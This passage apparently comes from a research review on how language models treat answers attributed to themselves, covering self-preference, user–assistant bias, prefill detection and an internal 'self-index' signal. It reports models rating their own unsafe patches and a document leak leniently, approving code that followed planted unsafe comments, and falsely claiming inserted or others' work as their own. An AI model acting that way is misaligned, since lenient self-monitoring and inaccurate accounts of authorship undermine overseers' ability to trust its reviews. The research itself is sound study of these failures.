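Another complication is that the request in both conditions was to keep or change "your answer", even though the model had not given an answer in the quoted condition. The model may have taken the quoted solution for its own. Ni acknowledges the problem and does not know which way it would bias the result.

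Kumaran and colleagues found the opposite with Gemma, whose extra resistance disappeared when they named another model as the author. Their visible answer was a single sentence without reasoning, which may explain the difference. Ni also tested bare answers. Against the bare wrong note, these gave 17.5 points of protection when presented as the model's own turn and 9.4 points when quoted. Against the false argument, they gave 7.5 points as the model's own turn and none when quoted. These estimates tend to agree with the Gemma result, but about a fifth of the replies in the quoted condition were unfinished, so Ni draws no conclusion from the estimates.

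The protection also made the model less likely to correct a wrong first answer. Given a bare note with the correct answer, the model corrected 80.2 percent of these mistakes when it saw no earlier solution, but only 23.3 percent when it saw its own faulty one. It also corrected fewer mistakes without advice when it saw its solution (8.5 against 21.4 percent). After allowing for this, the drop in corrections with the note was still about 40 points. Given a correct argument instead of a bare note, the model corrected far more of the mistakes, 71.4 percent, even with the faulty solution in view.

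When the faulty solution appeared as another participant's, the model corrected 44.8 percent of mistakes after a bare correct note, almost twice as many as when the solution appeared as its own. Of the results in Ni's experiment, this looks most like ownership-specific defence. However, the model also corrected more of these mistakes without advice. After adjusting for this, presenting the solution as the model's own reduced corrections by 40.3 points (likely range 15 to 64), and presenting it as another participant's reduced them by 31.6 points (likely range 10 to 53). When the note included a correct argument, the order reversed, with reductions of 7.2 points for the model's own solution and 13.9 for the other participant's. The correction data are therefore compatible with a large ownership effect or with none.

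### When the user and the assistant disagree

A simpler way to isolate the role is to have the user and the assistant contradict each other in equally plain statements. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, wrote nearly 3,000 short conversations of this kind. In one, the user says the chair is green, the assistant says it is yellow, and the user then asks what colour the chair is. In others, the two assign different numbers to the same letter. The model has no outside knowledge that could settle the question. The user's statement comes first in half of the conversations, so a preference for the latest statement cancels out.

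The user–assistant bias compares how often the model's answer matches each speaker:

bias = (answers matching the user − answers matching the assistant) / (answers matching either)

A score of 1 means that the model always sides with the user, and −1 that it always sides with the assistant. Pan and colleagues tested 26 commercial and 26 open-weight models. Applied to the answer shares they published, the formula gives these scores for some of them:

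| Model | Letters and numbers | Objects and colours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.70 | +0.86 |
| GPT-5 | −0.12 | +0.71 |
| o1-preview | −0.43 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base model | −0.12 | +0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | +0.53 | +0.95 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | +0.08 | +0.26 |

Most instruction-tuned models favoured the user, and GPT-4o did so more than any other commercial model. This fits its behaviour in the latitude experiment, where it abandoned its visible answer in most trials when the adviser disagreed. Pan and colleagues describe reasoning models as close to neutral, but they averaged the two tasks, and opposite tendencies can cancel out in an average. On letters and numbers, o1-preview chose the assistant's value more than twice as often as the user's.

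To find out which kind of training causes the bias, the researchers fine-tuned the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on several datasets. Training on human preferences (pairs of preferred and rejected replies) made both models favour the user more, while training on worked reasoning made them favour the user less. A dataset designed to reduce sycophancy had only a slight effect.

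The written reasoning of two models suggests why reasoning reduces the bias. Pan and colleagues read 100 examples from each. QwQ-32B looked for the latest value, regardless of who had given it, in 88 examples, and a distilled Llama model did so in 65. The models rarely gave the speaker's role as a reason, and when they did, they chose the assistant about as often as the user.

Most base models were close to neutral. One exception was the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, which averaged 0.28 over the two tasks, compared with 0.41 for the instruction-tuned version. Chat training therefore cannot explain all of that model's preference for the user.

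A model that favours the user is less likely to defend the assistant's earlier answer. If the keep rate rises when an experimenter moves an answer from the assistant's turn to the user's, the model may still tend to defend its own answers but defer to users more strongly. The two tendencies can also change independently. Pan and colleagues could shift the bias in either direction with a few hundred steps of training on similar conversations, and the shift carried over to debates about philosophy and public policy.

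Siding with the user may also be sensible in this task, because someone who calls a chair green and then asks for its colour probably expects to hear "green". Nobody challenged the assistant's statements, so the score measures how much weight a model gives to each role, not how firmly it defends an answer.

### Five formats for the same conversation

Presenting one exchange in several formats can show which feature of the assistant's turn makes a difference. Each format removes something from the ordinary conversation, but also disturbs something else:

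| Format | What it helps to isolate | What it disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| Native chat template | The effect in normal use | Nothing, but role, turn boundaries and position change together |
| Swapped roles | The role tokens around the answer | Who asks, who answers and what "my answer" means |
| Plain transcript with neutral names | The special tokens and the assistant role | The model's usual format, abilities and way of describing itself |
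| One user message | The boundaries between turns | The status of the history, which the user now reports |
| Base model | The effect of chat training | The ability to follow the request |

The swapped version of the latitude exchange would put "My answer is b" in the user's message and the adviser's opinion in the assistant's turn, without changing the words or their order. If the model favours whatever is in the assistant's turn, it should now side with the adviser. But the swap makes the conversation odd, because the user answers their own question. The model may also still treat each passage as coming from its original role. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that, in tests of four model architectures, a passage's style determined which role the model internally assigned to it, and role tags did not set a reliable boundary. Some swaps are also impossible. Laddha and colleagues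 found that the Qwen 3.5 template rejected any system message that did not come first.

A plain transcript replaces the role tokens with ordinary names, such as Speaker A and Speaker B, and the model writes the next line. But neutral names are hard to find. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, put a single word in front of the same wrong answer. GPT-5.5 adopted the answer in 95.6 percent of cases after "Instruction:", 72.4 percent with no label and 11.4 percent after "Example:". Even the made-up word "Zorple:" raised Llama-3-8B's rate from 73.4 percent without a label to 88.4 percent. An experimenter should therefore swap the two speakers' names in half of the trials.

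A model can also stay in character when it continues a transcript. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) reports that models continuing a human dialogue adapt to the particular speaker they replace. If Speaker B gave the earlier answer and the model writes B's next line, it may keep the answer because B would. The experimenter can measure this by having the model write for B in some trials and for a new Speaker C in others. If the difference between B and C is as large as the difference between the model's own answers and others' answers in the native format, the effect could be explained without the assistant role.

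Removing the template also makes a model's answers more varied. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared the native template, the same layout with meaningless tokens, plain "user" and "assistant" labels, and a bare instruction. Plain labels still restricted variety, and the bare instruction produced the most varied answers. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports that 14 models' metaphors about time also became much more diverse without the template.

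If the model with the 80–20 split in a plain transcript splits 95–5 with the template, its hidden baseline rises from 68 percent to 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 percent. An experimenter who compared only the keep rates would mistake this difference for a stronger tendency to keep an answer because the assistant gave it. Experimenters can avoid this mistake by measuring the hidden baseline in each format and comparing how far the keep rate rises above it.

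Removing the chat template can raise or lower accuracy. Yun and colleagues trained a small Llama model with the template. It solved 39.4 percent of school mathematics problems with the template and 23.9 percent without it, while its MMLU score was about 49 percent in both cases. By contrast, *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that the native template lowered mathematics accuracy in all six models tested. For some models, switching to a plain-text transcript may remove very little of the native format. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists a native template for DeepSeek-7B-Chat that is already plain text with the labels "User:" and "Assistant:".

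Putting the whole history into one user message keeps the native template but removes the boundaries between turns. This can also change how well a model performs. In *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), putting the history in a single prompt gave the best factual performance, better even than asking the final question alone, but also a higher risk of errors.

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested models on questions where another model disagreed with them. In one condition, the tested model's answer appeared in its own turn and the user replied with the other model's reasoning. In the other, both answers appeared side by side in one message, and the model had to choose the more accurate one. Seven of the eight models adopted the opposing answer more often in the conversation. Llama-3.3-70B did so 86.0 percent of the time in the conversation and 56.5 percent side by side. GPT-4o mini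 was the exception, at 37.6 percent in the conversation and 46.1 percent side by side.

Most of these models were less likely to keep their answer when it appeared in their own turn. A preference for the user could explain this, because only the conversational version presented the opposing answer as the user's reply. Only that version also asked the model to take the new reasoning into account. A closer comparison would use the same request in both formats and label the quoted challenge in the single message as the user's.

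Testing a base model, which has had no chat training, helps show whether a tendency comes from that training. Armstrong's results for base models suggest that at least some consistency does not come from it. But base models often do not answer the question. In Pan and colleagues' colour task, 39 percent of the answers from the two smallest Llama base models matched neither speaker. To make the comparison fairer, Pan and colleagues also gave every open-weight model the same opening words, such as "The color of the chair is", and measured the probability that each speaker's colour would come next. The user's colour had an average log-probability advantage of 0.07 in the Llama-3.1-8B base model and 7.76 in the instruction-tuned version.

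Comparing a base model in plain text with a chat model in its template changes the weights and the format at once. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) added a third condition, the chat model in plain text. Eight pairs of models answered prompts about themselves, and a judge model counted disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". These appeared in 12 percent of replies from the base models, 36 percent from the chat models in plain text and 53 percent from the chat models with the template. Changing the weights therefore added 24 percentage points, and adding the template added another 17.

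The same three conditions would work for comparing how often a model keeps its own answer with how often it keeps another's. But Maczan found that without the template, the chat models made fewer disclaimers and claimed feelings or experiences in 15 percent of replies, compared with 1 percent with it. So if a model stops defending an earlier answer in a plain transcript, this may be because it no longer writes as the assistant that gave the answer.

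## Comparing text the model wrote with text it did not write

Many experiments on ownership, including Armstrong's and most of Tsui's, put answers in the assistant's turn that the tested model never gave. The model may not treat these answers as its own. Answers the model did write avoid this problem, but they are also unusually probable and familiar to the model, which confounds the test. Experimenters therefore have to vary who wrote a text separately from whom it is attributed to.

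A model has access to an earlier answer only through the text of the conversation, so it will respond to the same string in the same way whoever wrote it. Who wrote the answer can affect the response only through features of the text, such as its style, its probability and its mistakes.

A bare answer such as "My answer is b" reads the same whoever wrote it, so genuine and planted answers differ only in how often each option appears. If the model chooses a 80 percent of the time and b 20 percent, the hidden baseline for a genuine answer is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent. If the experimenter tosses a coin to choose the planted answer, the baseline is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50 percent. Genuine answers then appear to have an 18-point advantage that has nothing to do with ownership. Planting a in 80 percent of trials, or comparing only trials that show the same answer, removes this advantage.

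### Models rating their own code

Khullar and colleagues worked with longer texts and varied attribution and origin independently. They had ten models rate code and other actions in three formats. In the baseline format, the text appeared in a user message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, it appeared as the assistant's earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model wrote the text and rated it in a single reply. The text was either on-policy (generated by the rater) or off-policy (from another model or a person).

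One task used SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues. The models wrote patches for these issues and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. Each patch then passed or failed the project's own tests. Khullar and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

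When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh user message, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patches were in a previous assistant turn and 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated them in the same turn. This means GPT-5 ranked about 1 pair in 100 wrongly in the baseline format, and about 8 and 11 in the other two.

Adding the same amount to every rating would not change the AUROC, so the ratings of failing patches must have risen relative to those of passing ones. Khullar and colleagues conclude that the bias is stronger for poor work. The rating scale may contribute, because a good patch already rated 9 out of 10 can hardly be rated any higher.

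The effect on decisions could be large. In another task, the researchers added code comments instructing the models to do something unsafe, and kept the patches in which a model had complied. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the format implied that it was the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline format and 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

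These ratings measure leniency, since nobody asked the models to give up a patch or showed them evidence against it. A lenient reviewer is less likely to find a reason to change its work, but might still change it readily if someone else pointed out a fault.

### Separating origin from format

The format alone could explain the fall in GPT-5's AUROC, because it might make a model lenient towards any text placed in its own turn. To check this, Khullar and colleagues also had the models rate one another's work. This check requires a difference-in-differences, which measures how much more the format changes a model's ratings of its own text than its ratings of other text.

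Suppose that models A and B each write patches and rate both sets, first in a user message and then in their own previous turn. These are invented average ratings out of 10:

| Rater | A's patches | B's patches |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 → 7.0 (+2.0) | 6.0 → 6.5 (+0.5) |
| B | 4.5 → 5.5 (+1.0) | 6.5 → 8.0 (+1.5) |

A's own patches gain 2.0 points when they appear in A's turn, and B's patches gain 0.5, so the difference-in-differences for A is 1.5 points. Subtracting the baseline ratings removes A's general strictness and any difference in quality that affects both formats equally. Subtracting the gain for B's patches removes the part of the format's effect that applies to all patches.

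The result can still be wrong if the format affects the two sets of patches differently. In this example, A's patches gain half a point more than B's regardless of who rates them, perhaps because they contain more errors and have more room to rise. This makes the estimate too high for A, at 1.5, and too low for B, at 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5. Averaging over both raters cancels it out:

[(2.0 + 1.5) / 2] − [(0.5 + 1.0) / 2] = 1.0

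Khullar and colleagues published grids showing the shift for each combination of rater and author. For correctness, security risk and the harmfulness of short stories, the largest shifts tended to occur when the rater and the author were the same model. Replying to a reader of their online post about the study who proposed averaging over pairs of models, they added that models showed little leniency towards their own work in the baseline format. The combination of the model having written the text and the text appearing in the model's own turn therefore seems to matter more than either alone.

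The grids are better evidence than the AUROC comparison in the main text, in which Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches and scored 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn formats. That comparison keeps the patches the same but changes the rater, so any difference may arise just because GPT-5 is more sensitive to the format than Claude.

The paper gives two accounts of how the researchers presented other models' text. According to the methods section, they inserted it into the rater's own turn, as if the rater had written it. According to an appendix, they told the rater that a different model had generated it. If they told the rater this about text in its own turn, the rater's patches and the other models' patches would differ in stated as well as actual authorship, and the comparison would not isolate the effect of actual authorship.

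The first description is probably correct. The captions define the shifts as the gap between baseline and previous-turn ratings for each pair of models, and the online reply uses "other-attributed" only for the baseline. So the raters most likely saw another model's patch presented as their own, and any statement that it was not theirs appeared only in the fresh user message. The same-turn results for other models' text are harder to interpret, because the methods section also says the paper presents none.

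The format can also change ratings of text that the rater did not write. Making essays from other sources look like the rater's own shifted the average harmfulness score by between −2.42 points (Gemma 3 27B) and +0.74 points (Claude 3.5 Haiku), and seven of the ten shifts were negative. The table labels negative shifts as self-critical, but the text describes leniency as more common, so one of them may have the sign reversed. In either case, some models became more lenient and others harsher.

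The shifts average −0.48 points, but the average absolute shift is 0.75. Averaging over models could therefore understate how much the format affects each one. The difference-in-differences should subtract each model's own response to foreign text, not the average across models.

### Recognition, probability and shared mistakes

Khullar and colleagues infer from the diagonal pattern that models recognize their own output "in some way". The pattern rules out a format effect that is the same for all text. But a model's own text differs from other text in ways that could affect the ratings even if the model does not recognize the text as its own.

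One of these is probability. Researchers usually measure it as perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gave every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that language models gave text with lower perplexity higher scores than human evaluators did, whether or not the models had written it. A model could therefore favour its own writing only because it is familiar.

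A preference for familiar text could explain the diagonal pattern only if it were stronger in the assistant's turn. A constant preference would also raise the baseline ratings, so the subtraction would remove it. The preference could be stronger in the assistant's turn because a familiar patch there looks like a natural part of the model's reply, and approval may be the most likely continuation. A patch in an unfamiliar style might stand out from the rest of the reply and prompt a closer look.

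*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether perplexity accounts for self-preference in ordinary judging, where the format stays the same. For each of nine open-weight judges, it sorts the rated texts into four groups by perplexity. In the group with the lowest perplexity, the self-preference ratio was 1.48 on a coding benchmark and 1.03 on a health benchmark, where 1 means no self-preference. Low perplexity therefore does not seem to explain all of the preference on code. But each group covers a wide range of perplexity, and a judge's own texts could still have the lowest perplexity within the group.

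There is also some direct evidence that models can recognize their own text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own text from that of other models and people better than chance. Fine-tuning that improved a model's self-recognition also strengthened its preference for its own text. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), recognition and self-preference had a correlation of 0.63 across more than 6,600 cases of harmful self-preference. However, a model that cannot tell which of two answers it wrote might pick the one it rates higher as its own. The two measures would then be correlated even if recognition did not cause the preference.

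Shared mistakes are another possible explanation. A model that makes an error may be unable to see it afterwards, and would then accept the same error from anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this in experiments where a judge compares its own answer with a better one. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and measured how much more likely the judge was to vote for its own:

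excess self-preference = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3 percent, only 6.5 points more than the average of about 28.8 percent it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 33.5 percent, 7.6 points less than it gave those of other models. Across all the experiments that Roytburg and colleagues repeated, this control accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference.

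GPT-5's near-perfect baseline AUROC shows that it could usually tell that its failing patches were worse than its passing ones, so an inability to see its own mistakes cannot explain its ratings. But if models check text in their own turn less carefully, the mistakes a model tends to make may be the first ones it overlooks. The security task adds to this problem because Khullar and colleagues kept only patches whose author had followed the unsafe comment. The comment had therefore already fooled every model that rated its own patches, while other raters may have been harder to fool.

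### When stating the author has an effect

Khullar and colleagues also tested whether naming the author was enough to produce the bias. They kept insecure patches in the baseline format and said that the rater had written them, said that another model had, or did not mention an author. Each model's average scores across these three conditions were typically within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Putting a patch in the turn of the model that wrote it changed the scores much more.

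In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that stated authorship had a clear effect. To get items that the models had produced but that carried no trace of their writing style, they had ten models choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, 30 times each. The choices still differed enough between models that a simple classifier identified the model from its selection 50.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance.

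Each model then rated its own selections and other models' on a seven-point scale. Chae and colleagues chose pairs of selections that the judge had scored about equally when it saw no label, and described each one as either "your own selection" or that of "another language model". They fitted this equation, with additional terms for the judge and the selection:

score = constant + 0.43 × (label says own) + 0.02 × (really own) − 0.01 × (both)

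Only the effect of the label was statistically significant. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. Six of them raised their scores above their unlabelled ratings when a selection was labelled as their own, and lowered them below those ratings when it was labelled as another model's. Comparing only the two labels would not have shown this.

The small effect of actual origin is not surprising, because the researchers had matched the pairs on the judge's own scores. The −0.01 is more informative because it means that a false claim of ownership raised the scores about as much as a true one. With Khullar and colleagues' patches, by contrast, the format had most of its effect when the rater had actually written the patch. This may be because a label states who the author is, while an earlier turn only implies it, and the text in that turn can make the implication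 more or less convincing.

The two results on stated authorship also differ less than they seem to. A shift of 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7 corresponds to about 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the label raised the overall score by 0.196 on a scale from 1 to 10, which is about 0.2 points on the 0 to 10 scale. Khullar and colleagues' data could easily contain an effect of that size, since averages there varied by up to half a point. The label also lowered the proposals' feasibility scores, so it does not simply make a model score everything higher.

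The type of task may matter too. A rater can look for specific faults in code, whereas the originality of a set of story elements is largely a matter of taste. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* also reports a label effect on a fairly subjective task. When the researchers swapped the authors' names on pairs of news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reversed their preferences.

Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity cannot explain their result, because the judges gave different scores to the same selection. That argument holds for the label effect, but it does not rule out an effect of familiarity in ordinary text, where a model's wording provides many more clues than its choice from a fixed list does.

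### The model's choice among options

Multiple-choice questions come closer to testing whether a model defends its answer. Khullar and colleagues had models rate every option, choose one, and then rate all the options again. Presenting any option as the chosen one might raise its rating, so as a control they also presented options the model had not chosen as if it had chosen them. They count the result as bias only if the model's real choice gains more than the others. They report that models raised their ratings of the options they had chosen, although the effects in question-answering tests were weaker and less consistent than those for code.

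This control accounts for the general effect of presenting an option as chosen. But the model presumably chose its option because it thought it was right, and it may accept a favourable description more readily when it already agrees. The free-choice artefact could also raise the chosen option's second rating, because the model rates the options before and after choosing. The baseline format, in which the model also chooses and rates again, should show the same rise, so the difference between the formats is better evidence than the rise alone.

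Khullar and colleagues included 1,000 invented questions with no answer, so factual knowledge cannot lead the model to favour an option. The model may still favour, for example, a particular letter or the longest option.

### Whether models notice planted text

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can tell that someone has inserted or altered text in their turn. They used harmless preference questions, such as tea or coffee, and kept those that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option, either as the start of the model's reasoning, the start of its reply or a complete earlier reply. After the model had continued, they asked it whether it had written all of the assistant's text.

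Claude Opus 4.5 correctly reported an insertion in 34 percent of cases with altered reasoning, 35 percent with an altered start to the reply and 9 percent with an invented earlier reply. It never reported an insertion in unaltered text. Four of the eight models, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, almost never reported an insertion.

Opus had written most of this text, because Wang and colleagues had instructed each model to write the argument against its own preference. So text from the tested model is not always text it would have produced in the conversation. Text should therefore count as "on-policy" only if the model generated it in response to the same prompt.

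When a different model reworded the inserted text, the odds that Opus would detect it rose almost fivefold. Rewording made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. Giving the models examples of their own normal replies to imitate lowered detection, and Opus's rates fell to 6, 0 and 0 percent. Style is therefore an important cue for some models.

In explaining why it identified earlier replies as foreign, Opus also cited an unfamiliar voice in 68.5 percent of cases and a contradiction with its later answer in 50.2 percent. The contradiction was available as a cue only because Wang and colleagues asked about authorship after the model had answered again. A model that had changed its answer could infer from the contradiction that the first answer might not have been its own.

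Some cues are unrelated to how the model writes. When the reasoning had been altered, Opus nearly always pointed to the visible tag around it, which Opus rarely uses for casual questions. In another test, the software had left hidden tags in GPT-5.2's messages, and removing them changed how often models disowned the text. Some models were also more likely to claim a coding session as their own if it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, said it remembered the "whole thinking process" behind a successful fix that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote.

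Models also abandoned inserted answers without reporting that anything was wrong. In 28 percent of trials with an invented earlier reply, Opus returned to its usual preference but still said that all the text was its own. It reported the insertion but kept the inserted answer in only 4 percent. In one conversation, the invented reply stated a preference for a manicured lawn over a wildflower garden. Opus switched to the garden and treated the inserted answer as its own, explaining that "my first answer leaned toward what's conventionally valued".

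Whether a model abandoned an answer depended most on whether it agreed with it. Across the eight models, the odds of moving away from the inserted position were 6.5 to 32 times higher when it opposed the model's preference. Rewording by another model had almost no consistent effect. So if a model gives up planted answers more readily than its own, the most likely reason is that it disagrees with them. This also applies to Kumaran and colleagues' odd–even test, in which they replaced Gemma's correct answer with one that Gemma would almost never give.

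These results may overstate how often a model would detect planted short answers, since a single letter has no style to recognize. In longer answers, detection could hide part of an ownership effect. Suppose that presenting an answer as the model's own raises the keep rate by 10 percentage points, but only if the model accepts the answer as its own. The measured effect would be 6.5 points if the model rejects 35 percent of planted answers as foreign, and 9.1 points if it rejects 9 percent.

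The true share is uncertain because the wording of the question affects detection. When Wang and colleagues let Opus reason first, or explained in detail how insertion works, it became much better at identifying invented earlier replies. In a separate test of 14 models, fewer than 1 percent of continuations mentioned tampering unprompted. But a model could give less weight to a planted answer without saying so, so silence does not prove that it accepts the answer as its own.

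### Matching the texts

To find out why a model is more lenient towards its own text, an experimenter can compare that text with others that share only some of its features. Each text would appear both in a user message and in the model's own turn, and the effect is the change between them. The three explanations then make different predictions:

| Text | Recognition | Text probability | Shared mistakes |
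|---|---|---|---|
| Another model's text, equally probable to the rater | smaller effect | same effect | smaller effect if the mistakes differ |
| Another model's text, with the same mistake but less probable | smaller effect | smaller effect | same effect |
| The rater's own text, reworded by a third model | smaller effect | smaller effect | same effect |

With an open-weight model, the experimenter can calculate the probability of each text directly. The experimenter should do this with the text placed in the assistant's turn, because it may be more probable there than in a user message. Other models' answers will usually be less probable than the rater's own, so the experimenter needs to collect many of them and select those with matching probabilities. The experimenter can also sample the rater's answers at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, to get text that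 the rater wrote but that is less probable.

Roytburg and colleagues' control would use two patches that both fail, but their mistakes might not match. One patch might contain a subtle error that the rater often makes, and the other an obvious one. To match the mistakes, the experimenter could select patches that fail the same tests for the same reason, or copy the error from the rater's patch into another model's patch.

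Wang and colleagues found that several models were slightly more suspicious of paraphrased text and of text in an imitated style. A third model should therefore reword both the rater's text and the other models' text, as Chae and colleagues did with research proposals, so that any traces of rewording appear in both. For code, a program can rename the variables and change the layout, and the project's tests can confirm that the patch still behaves the same way.

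The experimenter can measure recognition by asking the model who wrote the text, in a copy of the conversation, before the model has had a chance to change its answer. The texts used in this test should also be equally successful, because some models attribute good work to themselves regardless of who did it.

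## Finding and editing the internal signal that marks text as the model's own

An experimenter who works only with prompts cannot change who appears to have given an answer without also changing some tokens. Chen and colleagues kept the wording of the false claim identical, but even they had to add a second copy of it in a new message. Such changes could affect the keep rate by themselves, and the experimenter cannot tell from the model's replies whether they did.

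With an open-weight model, an experimenter can change what the model computes from a text without changing the text itself. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates at each layer using the tokens that came before. If some of these numbers encode that a message is the assistant's, the experimenter can overwrite them partway through the computation.

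Finding such a record doesn't show that the model uses it. For example, in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026), a signal for a source's authority fitted on facts about states was still readable on facts about countries, and vice versa, but editing it had a negligible effect on which source the model followed.

### A mark on the assistant's messages

Li and colleagues looked for an internal signal that marks text as the model's own in 25 open-weight chat models from 14 developers. They placed each of 150 short texts in an assistant message, a user message and a system message. The texts were neutral descriptions, such as a list of the entries on a ledger page, with no "I" or "you" and no instructions. In most chat templates, the three versions differed only in the role word and any formatting the template adds to assistant messages.

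They write the activations at one layer, for one token of the text, as a sum:

h(role) ≈ c + 1[role = assistant] × u + ε(role)

Here c is the content, which is the same in all three slots, and ε is everything else that varies with the role. The term 1[role = assistant] equals 1 in the assistant slot and 0 elsewhere, so the offset u is added only to the assistant's messages. Li and colleagues call this offset the self-index. If it is larger than ε, the user and system versions of a text should lie close together, and the assistant version should lie farther from both.

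They test this with the distances D between the three versions:

R_A = D(user, system) / {[D(assistant, user) + D(assistant, system)] / 2}

Suppose the user and system versions are 2 units apart and each is 5 units from the assistant version. R_A is then 2/5 = 0.4, and the same ratio for the user or system slot is 5/3.5 ≈ 1.43. A layer carries the self-index if R_A is the smallest of the three ratios in at least 80 percent of the 75 texts set aside for testing. The researchers measure this both on the message and at the point where the model starts its reply, and a layer needs to meet the threshold at only one of them. A model has a self-index if at least one layer beyond the first third of its depth carries it.

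Thirteen of the 25 models met this criterion. It requires the assistant version to differ consistently, but the difference need not be large, so a tiny offset could pass.

The researchers then asked each model who had written the message: the assistant, the user or the system. They counted a model as recognizing its own messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for either of the others. Seven models did, and all seven had a self-index. Six had a self-index without recognizing their messages, and twelve had neither. If the two properties were unrelated, the probability that all seven would fall among the thirteen is

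C(13, 7) / C(25, 7) = 1,716 / 480,700 = 0.004

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k models from n. This treats the models as independent, although five of them are Qwen models. The pattern also depends a little on the 10-point margin. Moonlight-16B, which had no self-index, answered "you" for 66 percent of assistant messages and at most 59 percent of the others, so a 5-point margin would have made it an exception.

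The size of the recognition effect varied widely between models. With reasoning, gpt-oss-120b labeled 97 percent of assistant messages and none of the other messages as its own, while EXAONE-4.0.1-32B did so for 17 percent of assistant messages and at most 5 percent of the others.

In these tests the conversation opened with the assistant's message, which is unusual. Li and colleagues also tested 17 models with a user request first, as in the latitude experiment. Five recognized their own messages, and again all of them had a self-index. Gemma-4-31B had no self-index and didn't recognize its own messages when the assistant's message came first, but it had one and did recognize them when the user's request came first. Experimenters therefore need to look for the mark in the same kind of conversation as the main experiment will use.

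### Swapping the mark between two versions of a message

To test whether models use the self-index, Li and colleagues edited it in six of the models that recognized their messages, testing one of them both with and without extended thinking. They first ran the other 75 texts in both the assistant slot and the user slot. At each layer, they kept the eight directions along which the activations differed most between the two slots. A direction is a weighted combination of the activations, and each message has a value along it.

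To remove the mark from an assistant message, they ran the same text as a user message and saved its values along these directions. They then ran the assistant version and replaced its values with the saved ones at every layer. To install the mark, they did the reverse. In symbols, the edit is

x → x + (yB − xB)Bᵀ

where x is the state they edit, y is the state at the same place in the other version, and B holds the eight directions. If x has the value 6 along one of them and y has the value 1, the edited state has the value 1. Everything at right angles to the eight directions stays as it was.

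The table shows how often each model answered "you" before the edits, and how much of the gap between the two kinds of message each edit closed:

| Model | "You", assistant message | "You", user message | Gap closed by removal | Gap closed by installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no thinking | 80% | 4% | 100% | 65% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, thinking | 97% | 0% | 99% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% | 0% | 99% | 60% |
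| gpt-oss-120b | 99% | 0% | 97% | 52% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 41% | 9% | 130% | 126% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 24% | 5% | 90% | 103% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38% | 0% | 100% | 9% |

After removal, no model answered "you" for more than 7 percent of assistant messages. As a control, the researchers made the same replacement along eight random directions per layer, which changed the rate by at most 15 points. This control is convincing for the gpt-oss models but less so for EXAONE, where the whole gap was 19 points and the random edit closed about a fifth of it.

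Installing the signal worked less well in most models and barely worked in GLM. Using 64 directions per layer instead of eight raised GLM's figure only to 21 percent. The edits left the role header unchanged, so it still identified the message as the user's. If a model needs several signs of authorship before it claims a message, adding one might not produce a claim even though removing one could prevent it.

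The edits did not damage the models' ability to read or calculate. Every model was still right at least 93 percent of the time when asked to multiply two two-digit numbers or repeat the last number in the message. But these questions are easy, and a model could answer them correctly even if the edit had made it less sure of a doubtful answer.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the mark affects anything besides the answer to a direct question about authorship. Without asking the model who wrote any message, they had it play a guessing game in which the setter thinks of a number and the other player guesses it. One message says "I'm the setter", and the user then tells the model that it is its turn. The model should reply "Go ahead" if that message was the assistant's and guess a number if it was the user's.

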